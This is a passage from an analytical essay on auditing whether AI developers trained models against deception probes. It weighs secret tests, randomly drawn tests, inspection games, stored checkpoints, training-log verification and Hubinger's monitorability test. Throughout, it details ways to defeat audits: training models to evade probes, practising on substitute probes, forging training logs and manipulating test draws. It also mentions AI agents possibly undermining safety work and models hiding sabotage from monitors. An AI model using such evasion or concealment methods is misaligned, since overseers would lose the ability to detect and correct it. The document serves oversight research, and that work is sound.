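Reports between these extremes also cost more than they seem to. If there are r different ways to fail, the developer's plan branches r ways after each failure, and the bound for k tries becomes

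β(1 + r + r² + … + rᵏ⁻¹).

Even an auditor who only distinguishes a narrow failure from a clear one has r = 2, which raises her bound over five tries from 5% to 31%. But an honest company that has accidentally leaked a probe's output into the reward needs to know what the auditor found so that it can look for the leak, and a dishonest company could use the same explanation to improve its next attempt.

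The number k also has to include attempts by everyone who shares what they learn. Five companies that pool five failed attempts each can learn as much as one company can from 25.

### Reusing a secret test

If an auditor keeps the same secret test for years, a developer can learn from passes as well as failures. It could submit models it knows are compliant, or release several products and note which ones the auditor clears. Each answer can then be a pass or a failure, so there are up to 2ⁿ⁻¹ possible histories before the n-th submission. With β at 1%, the bound for a breaching model is 16% at the fifth submission and 128% at the eighth. Each answer reveals at most one bit, and each extra bit doubles the bound, which gives Amodei's warning about leaking bits a precise meaning.

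Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) worked out the general rule in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, where they studied how often analysts can reuse held-out data before its results stop being trustworthy. Suppose that for each message an analyst might receive about the data, the analysis she would then run has a probability of at most β of giving a misleading result. If there are N possible messages, the overall probability of a misleading result is at most Nβ. In an audit, the secret test is the held-out data, the verdicts are the messages, and a breaching model that passes is the misleading result.

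Their experiment shows that ordinary reuse of held-out data can quickly make results misleading, even if nobody intends to cheat. The researchers generated random data with 10,000 attributes per record and labels assigned by coin toss, so no classifier could have a true accuracy above 50%. A simulated analyst picked attributes that correlated with the label in both the training data and the 10,000 held-out records, then combined the best 500 into a classifier. It scored over 63% on the same held-out records. An honest company that reruns a secret audit after every fix could produce a false success in much the same way.

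Dwork and colleagues also proposed ways to make held-out data last longer. Thresholdout compares a result on the training data with the result on the held-out data. If they are close, the analyst gets only the training figure, which she already knew. If they differ, she gets the held-out figure with random noise added, which uses up part of a fixed budget. The method stops answering when the budget runs out. SparseValidate gives yes-or-no answers and limits how often one of the two can occur, which reduces the number of possible histories.

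An auditor could adapt the second idea by retiring her test after it returns a second failure. The nine answers before the tenth submission could then include at most one failure, which leaves 10 possible histories instead of 512. The bound for a breaching model at that submission would be 10%. This works best if most developers comply, because the test then returns few failures and stays in use longer.

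The analogy with held-out data fails because statisticians can shrink β exponentially by collecting more records, and an auditor can't do the same by running her test on more of the model's answers. With 10,000 held-out records, the chance that the measured accuracy of any one fixed classifier is off by 5 percentage points or more is at most 2e⁻⁵⁰, or about 4 in 10²². Statisticians could give out 60 yes-or-no answers, multiply that chance by 2⁶⁰, and still have a bound below 0.1%. For the auditor, more answers from the model reduce sampling error, but a model that has learned to evade her probe will evade it on the millionth answer as well as on the first. Her β depends on how different her possible tests are from one another, and on whether one breaching model can pass many of them.

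### Practising on substitutes

The main objection to secret tests is that an auditor can hide which test she will run, but the methods she chooses from are mostly public. Researchers have published many ways to build a probe, and anyone can think of comparing an old probe with a fresh one. The only secrets left may be which layer she reads, which questions she asks and how she fits the classifier.

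A developer can make those choices itself, repeatedly. It might build 50 probes from different layers and datasets, train the model to evade 40 of them, and check whether the other 10 still detect deception. If they don't, the auditor's probe will probably fail too. The developer can use this held-out test to estimate its chance of passing without using up an official attempt.

If this practice works well enough for one model to pass 40% of the tests the auditor might choose, β is 40% before she has reported anything. The likelihood ratio of a clean result could then be as low as about 2.4 even on a single try, assuming that compliant models pass 95% of the time. With three tries, the union bound is above 100%. Even withholding every verdict would not fix this. Whether practice works this well depends on how far it transfers to probes that the developer never saw.

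An auditor can't determine β from her own validation results, either. Those results show how often her test misses breaching models like the ones she tried, but β is the miss rate for the most evasive model a determined developer could build, and her sample may not include anything like it. She could get a better estimate by asking a team of researchers to build breaching models that pass her test, giving them the published literature and a large budget but no information about the test. Their success rate would give her a rough lower bound on β, since another team might do better. Nobody appears to have published such an exercise for tests of training against probes.

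An auditor could instead look for a method outside the published family. The road measurements of Volkswagen's cars worked because they differed in kind from the laboratory cycle. A secret variant of that cycle, with slightly different speeds, might well have triggered the same software. But a new kind of method for testing AI models is hard to validate in secret. Other researchers can't look for its false alarms or try it on models with a known history, so the auditor would be relying on a test that only she and her colleagues have examined. Opening the method to more criticism would also let developers learn more about it.

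Keeping a test secret also doesn't stop evidence from fading by accident. When Wang and colleagues trained their models further on clean data, the traces of benchmark contamination faded.

### When hiding the rule backfires

Ghalme and colleagues proved that secrecy can make the person who keeps the secret worse off. In their model, a bank uses a rule f to decide who gets a loan. Applicants can change their details at some cost, for instance by holding more credit cards, and the bank sets a higher bar because it expects them to. If the bank publishes f, applicants adjust to f. If it hides f, they adjust to a guess, f̂, which they form from the results of people they know. The "price of opacity" is

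err(f, f̂) − err(f, f),

where each term is the share of applicants whom the bank misjudges, and the second symbol in the brackets is the rule to which they adjusted. A positive price means that the bank makes more mistakes by hiding its rule.

Let E be the group of applicants who get a different decision depending on whether the rule is public or hidden. Ghalme and colleagues showed that everyone in E gets a loan under the public rule and a refusal under the hidden one. Secrecy therefore corrects a mistake for each unqualified person in E and creates a mistake for each qualified one. The unqualified people in E are all mistakes that the public rule makes, so their share of the population can't be larger than err(f, f). The price of opacity is then at least P(E) − 2·err(f, f), where P(E) is the share of applicants in E, and it must be positive whenever

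P(E) > 2·err(f, f).

If the public rule misclassifies 5% of applicants and E contains 12% of them, hiding the rule lowers the bank's accuracy by at least 2 percentage points. E can be large even if applicants guess the rule quite well. Those who need to improve their details do so only as much as they think necessary, so they end up close to the threshold, and a slight misjudgement can leave them below it.

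In simulations based on 20,222 real loan requests, secrecy lowered the bank's accuracy by about 9 percentage points when applicants had seen few earlier decisions, and still by about 4 points when each had seen 4,096. Among the applicants with the least information, the hidden rule wrongly refused roughly half of the qualified applicants who would have been approved under a public rule. The condition is sufficient but does not always hold, and the researchers also constructed a case in which secrecy made the bank more accurate.

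Auditors are often closer to that last case. Suppose half of all audited developers are in breach, and all the developers in breach could pass a published test. The published test would misjudge at least 50% of developers, so the theorem would apply only if E contained more than 100% of them, which is impossible. The theorem therefore can't show that secrecy hurts the auditor here. Most of the developers whose results change would be guilty ones who can no longer prepare, and auditors keep the test secret to catch them.

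The loan result is more relevant where most developers comply but some need preparation to pass. If a company has legitimately trained its model to be more honest, the model may show a gap between old and fresh probes that looks like a breach. With a public test, the company can find the gap before the audit, work out the cause and keep the checkpoints that prove it, whereas with a secret test it learns of the gap when it fails. How much this matters depends on how often compliant models produce false alarms.

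### A test that outsiders cannot check

Such false alarms are also harder to correct when the test is secret. If an auditor with a 5% false alarm rate examines 20 compliant models a year, she will wrongly accuse about one developer a year. Unless the developer knows what she measured, it can't show that drift or a difference in set-up caused the result. If she explains the result well enough for the developer to contest it, the test is no longer secret.

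The public worries instead that the auditor passes models too easily. She may be incompetent, depend on the developer for future work, or lower the threshold after seeing a result that would embarrass an important company. Readers of a published test can check whether it has any power, and other researchers can run it on models with a known history. When an auditor says only that a model passed a secret test, readers have to trust the auditor instead of the developer. That may be an improvement, since she has less to gain from a clean result, but they still have no evidence to examine.

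The auditor can partly remedy this by publishing a cryptographic hash of her test before the audit. The hash is a short string computed from the full description of the test, including the threshold. Others can learn practically nothing about a sufficiently detailed test from its hash, and the auditor could not feasibly find a different test with the same hash. After reporting her verdicts, she publishes the description. Anyone can then confirm that she ran the test she had committed to and judge whether it was a good one.

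But the auditor can use a test only once this way, because developers can train their next models against it after she reveals it. She can use it on several companies' models if she examines them in the same round and reveals the test after the last verdict. She still needs a new test for each round, and each one she reveals shows developers more about the kind of test she tends to choose. That makes their substitutes more realistic, so β is likely to rise from one round to the next unless she keeps finding tests that differ from those she has revealed.

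## The view that randomly drawn tests escape the regress

An auditor can publish all her tests and still leave the developer unsure which ones she will run. She waits until the developer has finalized its model, then draws a few tests from the published set at random. Nobody can leak the selection before the draw, because even she doesn't know it, and she can reuse the set later. Unlike keeping the tests secret, publishing them lets other researchers check them and lets an honest developer run them before the audit. The drawback is that a dishonest developer can also run the whole set beforehand.

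Ederer, Holden and Meyer (2018), in *Gaming and strategic opacity in incentive provision*, trace the idea to Jeremy Bentham, who argued in 1830 that civil service candidates would have to prepare every part of a subject if they could not know which part the examiners would test.

### How much the draw adds

Suppose the published set contains 20 tests, the auditor draws 4, and the developer has already defeated 15. Assume that an undefeated test always catches the breach and a defeated one never does. The breach then passes only if all four tests come from the defeated 15:

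C(15,4) / C(20,4) = 1,365 / 4,845 ≈ 28%,

where C(n,4) is the number of ways to choose 4 tests from n. A developer that has defeated three quarters of the tests therefore still fails 72% of the time. If it has defeated 19, the breach passes 80% of the time, and if it has defeated all 20, the breach always passes.

Real tests also miss some breaches that nobody has tried to hide. If each undefeated test has an independent 30% chance of missing the breach, the developer that has defeated 15 tests passes 44% of the time instead of 28%. If that developer may resubmit the same model for a fresh draw after each failure, it passes within three attempts 63% of the time, even if undefeated tests never miss. The auditor therefore has to limit attempts, as it does with secret tests because of the union bound.

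The auditor would catch more breaches by running all 20 tests, since a developer that had defeated 19 of them would then fail for certain. She draws only a few because tests cost money and require access to the model, and because false alarms accumulate. If each test wrongly flags 5% of compliant models, independently of the others, running all 20 would flag 64% of compliant models, while running 4 would flag 19%. Stricter thresholds would reduce the false alarms but miss more breaches. If the auditor draws 4 tests at random, the developer still has to prepare for all 20.

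Random drawing works only while defeating the whole set of tests is too difficult. Some tests may fail together, and 20 tests that do so count as only one. An auditor who knows which tests tend to fail together can improve the draw by choosing from each group. Suppose the 20 tests form four families of five, and any method that defeats one member of a family defeats the other four. A developer that has defeated three families passes a random draw of four tests 28% of the time, but it always fails if the auditor draws one test from each family.

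The random draw also doesn't stop the developer from optimizing against all the published tests together. When the auditor draws a single test, a model's chance of passing is its average pass rate over the set. The developer can raise that average without knowing which test the auditor will draw. At each of many training steps, it can pick one of the tests at random and adjust the model to do better on it. It can also choose among finished versions by their average pass rates.

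### When a breach still pays

Known tests can deter a breach if defeating them costs more than G, the value of the breach to the developer. With a random draw, the developer also has to weigh the risk of getting caught. Let F be the penalty if the auditor catches it, p(d) the probability that she catches a developer that has defeated d tests, and K(d) the cost of defeating them. A developer that cares only about money will keep its promise if, for every possible d,

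G < p(d) · F + K(d).

If the developer also loses its gain when it fails the audit, F includes that loss.

In an invented example, a breach is worth $100 million, the penalty is $200 million, and each of 20 tests costs $4 million to defeat. If the developer defeats none of the tests, it pays the full $200 million. If it defeats 15, it spends $60 million and faces an expected penalty of about $144 million, or $204 million in total. If it defeats 19, the total is $116 million. In each case the breach costs more than it brings in. But defeating all 20 costs only $80 million and removes the penalty, so the developer does that and makes $20 million.

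When every test costs the same to defeat, the developer's least costly way to commit the breach is to defeat either none of the tests or all of them. Each additional test it defeats improves its chance of escaping the penalty at least as much as the one before, so if defeating some is worthwhile, so is defeating the rest. The auditor can deter the breach only if the penalty and the cost of defeating the whole set both exceed G. Under these assumptions, drawing four tests deters the developer no better than drawing one.

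The number of tests drawn does matter if some cost much more to defeat than others. Suppose the first 19 tests cost $4 million each to defeat, as before, but the last costs $200 million. The developer defeats 19 tests for $76 million and hopes that the last one isn't drawn. If the auditor draws one test, the expected penalty is only $10 million, and the breach still pays. If she draws four, the expected penalty rises to $40 million and the developer's total expected cost to $116 million, so the breach no longer pays. One test that is very expensive to defeat can therefore deter a breach even when the others are weak, provided that the auditor draws enough tests.

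### What economists have proved about random inspection

Economists and game theorists have studied similar problems. *Inspection Games* (Avenhaus, von Stengel and Zamir, 1995) surveys a field that grew out of work on arms control in the 1960s. One of the field's main questions is how an inspector with a limited number of inspections should use them against someone who may break the rules.

Von Stengel's *Recursive Inspection Games* (2014) analyses a game in which the inspector has fewer inspections than there are periods to cover. The inspectee sees each inspection as it happens. An inspection always catches a violation committed in the same period, but not one committed in any other. If the inspectee expects an inspection, it complies, and the inspection is wasted. If it expects none, it violates, and the inspector would have done better to inspect. Neither side can therefore settle on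 a predictable plan, so both randomize in equilibrium.

In the smallest case there are two periods, one inspection and one possible violation, with a penalty as large as the reward. The inspector's best strategy is to inspect in the first period with probability 1/3 and otherwise in the second. An inspectee that violates in the first period succeeds with probability 2/3 and is caught with probability 1/3, so its average gain is a third of the reward. If it waits, it can violate safely only if the inspector has already used the inspection, which happens with probability 1/3, so its average gain is the same. The inspector favours the second period because inspecting in the first leaves the second unguarded.

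The same schedule is more effective if the inspector commits to it by announcing his probabilities and using a device that others can verify, such as a roulette wheel, to decide when to inspect. Von Stengel shows that the inspectee then complies for as long as inspections remain, whereas without commitment it violates some of the time. This result assumes that both sides prefer compliance to a detected violation, because a detected violation means that the inspections have failed to deter. The result gives an auditor a reason to publish the rules of the draw and never to reveal that she has used up her budget for the year.

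In this model, however, the inspectee can avoid an inspection only by choosing when to act, and can't make an inspection fail. The theory therefore supports choosing at random which developers, models or stages of training to audit. It offers much less guidance on choosing among tests that a developer can defeat in advance, which is where the regress arises.

In *Speeding, Terrorism, and Teaching to the Test*, Lazear (2006) asked when schools should announce exactly what an exam will cover, using speeding drivers as a metaphor. Suppose police can patrol 10 miles of a 100-mile road, and speeding is worth $5 a mile to a driver. If the fine is $100 and the patrols are hidden, the driver expects to pay $10 for each mile of speeding, so he obeys the limit everywhere. If the fine is $30, he expects to pay only $3 a mile and speeds everywhere. The police would then do better to announce their positions,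 because he would at least slow down on those 10 miles. Hidden patrols therefore work better only when the chance of detection times the fine exceeds the gain from speeding. Lazear concludes that incentives must be concentrated for people who find it hard to act, so schools should tell students who find learning hard exactly what the test requires.

In related work on policing, *A Rational Theory of Random Crackdowns*, by Eeckhout, Persico and Todd (2005), concludes that the best strategy for minimizing crime can include occasional, random periods of intense surveillance. An auditor with a small budget might likewise examine a few training runs thoroughly instead of all of them superficially.

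Announcing the tests themselves is less useful, because a developer that passes four announced tests may have defeated only those four. By contrast, a driver who brakes for a police car does slow down, and a student who studies the announced topics does learn them. When penalties are low, the auditor would do better to announce which training runs she will examine but still choose the tests at random.

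Ederer and colleagues examine incentive schemes that hide how much each part of a job will count. In their model, an employee works on two tasks and privately knows which one he finds easier. The employer wants a balance of effort between them. If she announces fixed rates of pay, at least one type of employee will neglect the harder task, and letting employees choose from a menu of pay schemes doesn't solve this. Under the random scheme, she decides by lot, after the work is done, which of two formulas to use:

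w = α + βx₁ + kβx₂ or w = α + βx₂ + kβx₁,

where w is pay, x₁ and x₂ are the measured results of the two tasks, α is a fixed sum, β is the higher rate of pay and k, which lies between −1 and 1, sets how much less the other task earns. An employee who dislikes risk will work on both tasks to protect himself against the draw.

The employer has to compensate the employee for the extra risk, so randomness isn't always worth its cost. Ederer and colleagues prove that an announced scheme is better if the employee has no private knowledge of which task he finds easier, if he isn't risk-averse enough to work on both, or if the employer gains too little from balanced effort. They also prove that the random scheme is better in certain limiting cases, such as when the employee's preference between the tasks is small, or when he is very risk-averse and the employer can measure results almost exactly.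 These proofs assume that pay is a linear function of results once the draw is made. If the employer could use arbitrarily complicated formulas, an announced scheme could do better than the random one.

The result depends on risk aversion, and it is unclear how risk-averse an AI company would be. A company that would lose its main product after one failed audit might be very cautious, while one with many products and patient investors might care only about the average outcome, as in the deterrence condition. A more serious problem is that the employer benefits from effort on either task, whereas a developer can prepare for a forensic test by complying or by concealing a breach. A random draw encourages the developer to prepare for all 20 tests but doesn't affect whether it complies or conceals.

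### Fixing the model before the draw

If a developer sees which four tests were drawn before it hands over the model, it needs to defeat only those four. It could keep several versions of the model ready and submit whichever one passes. It could also replace the checkpoints that the drawn tests will examine, or provide a different "old probe" for the comparison with a fresh one. The developer therefore has to commit to the model, the checkpoints and the old probe by publishing a cryptographic hash of each file before the auditor draws the tests.

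A scheme designed for a different problem shows why the order matters. Customers who pay for a large language model over the internet can't easily tell whether the provider has answered with a cheaper one. Under an earlier scheme called SVIP, a customer could ask, after receiving a reply, for numbers computed from the advertised model's activations. A dishonest provider could answer its users with the cheap model and send only these checks to the advertised one. Liu (2026), in *Committed SAE-Feature Traces for Audited-Session Substitution Detection in Hosted LLMs*, makes the provider commit before it knows what the verifier will check:

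1. For each position in the text, the provider runs the activations at a published layer through a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks them down into a large number of features, of which only a few are active at once. It records the 32 strongest.
2. The provider hashes each record, then combines the hashes in pairs until a single one remains. This structure is called a Merkle tree. The provider publishes the final hash with the reply.
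3. The verifier picks positions at random and asks for their records. The provider can't change a record at this stage, because it would no longer match the published hash.
4. The verifier compares the records with a public library of 96 reference patterns from the advertised model, and rejects the reply if they differ too much. (Liu calls these patterns "probes", but they are not classifiers that predict a property such as deception.)

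Liu tested the scheme on three advertised models with between 1.7 and 9 billion parameters, and it rejected all 17 attempts at substitution. An SVIP-style check, tested on 11 of those attempts, accepted every substitute. Committing added 18.5% to the provider's running time when it handled one request at a time, but at most 2.1% when it handled 32 together.

Some of the attackers could read the entire library and trained a substitute to match it. The best of them still scored 2.8 times the rejection threshold. This suggests that a public set of checks can withstand some optimization, but Liu reports that the attackers used only about 24 minutes on one graphics processor and spent roughly $0.32. A developer trying to pass an audit could spend millions of times more.

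Another experiment resembles a random draw more closely. A simulated forger designed fake records to match half of the library, and Liu then scored them against the other half. Lower scores are better for the forger, and its median score rose from 40 on the half it had prepared for to 53 on the other. But the threshold was about 1.5, so the forger failed badly even on the half it knew. The experiment therefore can't show whether a random draw would catch a forger that could defeat the known half.

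The scheme checks only which model produced a reply, and that check is statistical. A provider could answer with a cheaper model while running the advertised one to produce the records. On the system Liu tested, this took 97% as long as honest service, so the provider would save almost nothing by cheating.

The scheme can't show how the developer trained the advertised model, because the reference patterns come from that same model. Suppose a developer trained its model against a deception probe and then served that model to customers. Its records would match the library, even on any features the training had altered, and the scheme would correctly find no substitution. In a forensic audit, this kind of check could help confirm that customers receive the model whose weights the developer committed to, but the auditor would still need forensic tests to look for a breach.

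The draw also has to be fair. If the four tests were calculated from the hash of the model's weights, anyone could verify the choice, but the developer could keep changing an insignificant digit in the weights and recomputing the hash until it got a draw it could pass. If it had defeated 15 of the 20 tests, this would take fewer than four attempts on average. The random numbers should come from a source that neither side controls and that nobody can predict before the commitment, such as a public lottery on a later date.

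### Testing old checkpoints with new methods

A developer can prepare for every test in a published set, but not for methods that nobody has invented yet. If it commits to its checkpoints today and keeps them, an auditor can examine them years later with whatever methods exist by then. This in effect adds future tests to the set she draws from.

Olympic anti-doping authorities already do this with athletes' samples. They took about 5,000 samples at the 2012 London Games, and laboratories reported only around ten positives at the time. The authorities kept the samples and later retested a selection with improved methods, some of which could detect longer-lasting traces of steroids. The International Testing Agency counted 73 doping violations from the retests, and 31 medals were withdrawn. Athletes who had stopped taking steroids early enough to pass the 2012 tests could not have planned for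 the later ones. The authorities chose many of the samples for retesting based on intelligence, so the figures don't show what a purely random draw would have found.

Retesting could also make a breach unprofitable. In the earlier example, the developer spent $80 million to defeat all 20 tests and gained $100 million from the breach. Suppose there is also a 30% chance that a new method exposes the breach eight years later, with the same $200 million penalty. If the developer discounts future costs by 10% a year, this adds about $28 million to the expected cost today, bringing the total to $108 million, more than the breach gains. With a lower chance of discovery or a longer delay, the breach might be profitable again. The penalty must also still matter after eight years. Officials can take back an athlete's medal years later, but by then a developer may have retired the model and spent the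 revenue.

Custody is harder to arrange for checkpoints than for urine samples. Anti-doping authorities hold the samples themselves, whereas a developer would normally keep its own checkpoints. If the developer published a hash of each checkpoint, it couldn't alter one unnoticed, but it could still delete one, so the rules would have to treat a missing checkpoint as a failed test. An outside custodian would solve that problem but create another place from which someone could steal the weights. Storage is affordable. A hundred checkpoints of a trillion-parameter model, at two bytes per parameter, take up 200 terabytes. At an assumed price of 2 cents per gigabyte per month, keeping them for ten years would cost about $480,000.

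A future auditor would also need to know how often her new method raises false alarms on models from 2026. Chemists can check a method on fresh samples prepared with and without a steroid, but it may be impossible to reproduce old training methods once the software and staff are gone. Developers or auditors could prepare now by storing smaller models with known training histories alongside the checkpoints, so that she can try her method on them before accusing anyone.

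Stored checkpoints still don't guarantee that future tests will detect what today's tests miss. The London retests worked because the old samples contained traces that earlier methods could not detect. If training against today's probes also hides the signal from probes designed in 2034, an auditor who waits eight years to use those probes will still miss it.

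## The view that the audit should look at training records, or at monitorability itself

To find out whether a developer trained its model against a probe, an auditor with access to the training process may do better to examine that process than to look for traces in the finished model. She would read the code that computed the rewards, find out where the training data came from and question the staff. Developers keep monitors out of training so that the monitors keep working, and some researchers would have the auditor test whether they still work instead of checking compliance.

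### What the training process can show

Such an auditor would check claims like the one Anthropic made in its April 2026 risk report on its model Claude Mythos Preview. The company wrote that it does "not train against any chains-of-thought or activations-based monitoring, with two exceptions". Both exceptions concern chains of thought. Unlike the passage on training in Anthropic's February report, this statement covers activations, but outsiders have only the company's word for it.

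Reward code is the most direct evidence. The auditor reads the program that turns each attempt into a reward and lists everything it can access. If a probe's score is among the inputs, she has found a possible breach without testing the model. One of Anthropic's exceptions was of this kind, because a technical error in some training environments let reward code read the model's chains of thought. Such errors are found only if someone checks the code, and Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* points out that this one went unnoticed long enough to affect three models, and that a smaller error had already exposed chains of thought in one of them. An automated scan can read the code of every past run, which is how OpenAI discovered its own accidental grading of chains of thought, but it finds only the kinds of leak its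 designers thought of.

Data lineage is the record of where each training example came from and which filters it passed through. Anthropic's other exception would appear in this record and not in the reward code. The company had trained on transcripts of earlier models after screening some of them with filters that could read chains of thought. Discarding the examples that a monitor flags breaks the promise through the choice of training data.

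Anthropic also acknowledges that its monitors influence training indirectly, because staff sometimes act on what the monitors find. To limit this effect, the company says it treats its main detectors as a held-out test set. When a detector reveals a problem, staff write a simple evaluation that reproduces it, develop a fix against that evaluation, and train on data from a third source. An auditor with access to the company's records could check each stage and count how many times staff had gone through this procedure, which no forensic test could determine from the model's weights.

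Code and data rarely show why someone chose one version of a model over another, so for breaches by selection the auditor mostly has to ask the developer. For its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), for example, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, read an unredacted copy of Anthropic's report, got written answers to its questions and interviewed key employees. Its questions included how much training pressure could have affected the monitorability of chains of thought, and whether any employee had blown the whistle over the report or the evidence behind it. METR agreed that the risk of catastrophic sabotage was low, but it could not publish Anthropic's answers to its checklist of assumptions, so readers have to trust METR's reading of them.

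Protected whistleblowing lets employees report a violation without waiting for the auditor to ask the right question. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), which deals with agreements between states, rates both interviews and whistleblower programmes as highly feasible within a year. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, consider both relatively simple but of unclear effectiveness. Whistleblowing depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal they are, and interviews depend on how well those people can lie.

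Suppose each person who knows about a breach would independently report it with a probability of 5%. If 20 people know, the chance that nobody reports it is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. If only three know, it is about 86%. A dishonest company would tell as few people as possible and choose loyal ones, so the real odds may be worse. People also can't report a leak they haven't noticed. Interviews and whistleblowing are therefore most useful against deliberate breaches. Automated scans are most useful against accidental ones, because nobody has tried to disguise the code.

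### Records that an outsider can verify

An auditor who reads training records also needs to know that they describe the run that produced the model. Jia and colleagues proposed a way to check this in *Proof-of-Learning* (2021). The developer saves the model's weights every k steps and logs which examples it used in between. A verifier loads one saved set of weights, repeats the next k steps with the logged examples and accepts that stretch of the log if

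d(Wₜ₊ₖ, W′ₜ₊ₖ) < δ,

where Wₜ₊ₖ are the weights the developer saved, W′ₜ₊ₖ are the weights she obtained, d measures the distance between them and δ is a tolerance. The tolerance allows for the small differences between honest runs.

One main purpose of the scheme was to settle who owns a model, on the theory that a thief could not produce a convincing log with less computation than training the model takes. Fang, Jia and colleagues (2022), in *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think*, undermined that theory by forging logs that passed verification, using a fraction of the computation earlier forgeries needed. They exploited the tolerance and the fact that the verifier repeats only some of the steps. They concluded that building a provably robust version would require a better understanding of optimization in deep learning. *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks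 in Practice* (2024) explains that if a forged log and the real one contain different data but lead to the same model, a verifier can't tell which examples the model learned from.

A developer hiding a breach might also be willing to spend more on a forged log than the training itself cost, and the 2021 scheme did not try to stop that. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, set themselves this harder problem. One of their tools relies on a model's short-term memory for what it has just read. For a training example d and a checkpoint W, they compute

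M(d, W) = (average loss on unseen examples) − (loss on d),

where the loss measures how badly the model predicts a text. M jumps just after the model trains on d and then slowly fades. A verifier can therefore check whether each checkpoint best remembers the data that the log lists immediately before it. Choi and colleagues also derive the order of the examples from a hash of the whole dataset. Changing one example scrambles the entire order, so a developer can't easily find a false dataset that fits the real checkpoints.

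The new tests added as little as 1.3% to the computation needed for training, and in experiments on small language models they detected several kinds of forged training log. But Choi and colleagues say that the tests are not provably robust and would miss a modest amount of undisclosed data added in a few places. The tests also don't apply to reinforcement learning, because the model generates its own data during training, so nobody can fix the order of the data in advance. This is a serious gap for a promise about probes, because a developer training against a probe would most naturally include the probe's score in the reward.

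Later researchers have tried to replace statistical checks with exact ones. Akgül, Borg and colleagues (2025), in *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs*, use zero-knowledge proofs, which convince a verifier that a calculation was correct without revealing the private data in it. They report that these proofs can establish that a fine-tuned model came from a public starting model, a declared training program and a dataset fixed beforehand. Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *zkLLMPoT*, call this approach "prohibitively expensive at Transformer scale" for complete training runs, and certify the final checkpoint instead. The developer commits to its weights, the auditor chooses test texts, and the developer proves what the model does with them. For a model with 13 billion parameters, the operations they covered took 131 seconds to prove. The proving time doesn't depend on the length of the training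 because the proof doesn't cover the training, so an auditor looking for a breach would still be testing a finished model.

The other approach is to replay training exactly. Computers round the result of every addition, so the order in which a processor adds numbers affects the last digits. In *OPEN-1B*, Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026) fixed that order throughout a model's pretraining, the first stage of training, when it learns from a large body of text. Anyone can now repeat any step on ordinary hardware and get the same result to the last bit, so a checker no longer has to allow for the small mismatches that forgers exploited. The model has only 1.6 billion parameters, and training it this way cost about five times as much as an optimized conventional run.

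*ReplayAudit* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) uses replay to audit a company that fine-tunes a model for a client. The company seals its log before the auditor draws the steps she will repeat. If 10 of the log's 200 steps are false and she repeats 10 at random, she catches at least one about 41% of the time. If only one step is false, she catches it 5% of the time. She can improve these odds by focusing on steps with unusual figures in the log, but only if the false steps look unusual. With audits sized for a 90% chance of drawing a false step, focusing on unusual steps cut the auditor's time by 49% and 67% in two cases where the company had altered the learning rate. In a case where the company had skipped updates without leaving unusual figures, the audit took 38% longer.

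### Checking where the rewards came from

None of these demonstrations appears to include reinforcement learning. Suppose a sealed log recorded the reward for every attempt in a reinforcement learning run. The auditor could repeat some training steps to confirm that the recorded rewards produced the weight changes, but this wouldn't show how the rewards were calculated. She would also have to recompute them with the grader that the developer declared. If the developer had secretly subtracted a penalty λs, where s is the probe's score, the recorded rewards would be lower than the recomputed ones on the attempts that the probe flags.

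Graders are noisy, so she would need many attempts to detect this. If each grading has a standard deviation of 0.1 and the penalty lowers the rewards of flagged attempts by 0.02, then about 900 flagged and 900 unflagged attempts would put the difference three standard errors from zero. Unlike a probe that the model has learned to evade, this check gets more sensitive as she collects more data.

The developer could still bring the probe in through something it declares openly, such as a grader trained on the probe's past verdicts. The recomputed rewards would then match the log, even though the probe had shaped the model. The auditor would also need the grader's training records, and perhaps those of the models that produced the grader's data. The audit by Xia and colleagues has a related limit, since it confirms that the company used the data it had committed to but not that the data was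 harmless. They also stress that sealing a log only prevents later changes, so it doesn't correct anything that was false when the developer sealed it.

### What it takes to falsify a record

Training records can therefore be wrong, but not in the way forensic results can. A company that routinely releases whichever version passes can get a misleading forensic result without anyone intending to deceive, but training can't rewrite a log of what the reward code received. The log may have gaps or errors, but it can conceal a breach the company knows about only if somebody leaves something out or writes something false. The auditor can question that person, and a colleague who kept an old copy of the code can contradict them.

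This advantage depends on people knowing what happened in the training run. In its review of OpenAI's accidental grading, Redwood Research warned that such mistakes become more likely as companies hand over more of AI development to AI systems, which might overlook them or even try to undermine safety work. If an AI agent wrote the reward code and also summarized the logs, the record might be false even though no employee had lied. The auditor would then learn little from interviews and would have to rely more on replay and on reading the code herself.

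Checking the training process therefore does not end the regress, because the auditor then has to ask whether the records are complete and whether she can trust the machines that produced them. Baker and colleagues suggest security features inside AI chips, devices that intercept data passing between chips, and sensors that measure things like power use. These could help to confirm the declared work and to reveal computation that a developer left out of its records. But Baker and colleagues expect developers to be able to circumvent the hardware until much more research is done. Their proposals also cover only work that occupies thousands of chips for months, and a developer could train a model against a probe in a much shorter fine-tuning run.

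Even so, the auditor is better off than with forensic tests alone. Each new check on the records forces a dishonest developer to tell another lie that is consistent with its code, checkpoints, compute use and staff's memories, whereas another forensic test gives it another number to optimize.

### Hubinger's proposal to test monitorability

Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, would give compliance much less weight. In an online discussion in 2026, he argued that training against chains of thought is bad almost entirely because it may help models hide sabotage from the people who audit and monitor them. He said the same of "neuralese", in which a model reasons in internal numbers instead of words. Part of companies' current argument that their models are safe is that the models couldn't carry out sophisticated sabotage without giving themselves away. Hubinger proposed that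 developers test directly whether that is true.

Under his proposal, developers would agree to deploy a model internally only if it can't complete difficult sabotage tasks without a monitor catching it, even after a serious attempt to elicit its best performance. The monitor could use any interpretability technique the company uses in practice, possibly including probes. Hubinger suggested starting with a joint statement or a transparency requirement rather than a full ban.

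The rule would permit training against a probe. A developer that believed such training makes models more honest could do it and then show that its monitor still worked. If it couldn't show this, it could improve the monitor or undo the change that had caused the problem. Hubinger hoped that people who disagree about training on chains of thought could therefore accept the same rule.

Hubinger's test also has an advantage over a forensic test. A developer can pass his test by really making its model unable to commit sabotage unseen, which is the test's goal, while a developer that broke its promise can pass a forensic test only by concealing the breach. A model optimized against Hubinger's test might instead just perform badly on the test's tasks. Elicitation is supposed to rule this out. For example, evaluators can train the model to complete the tasks unseen and check whether it still fails.
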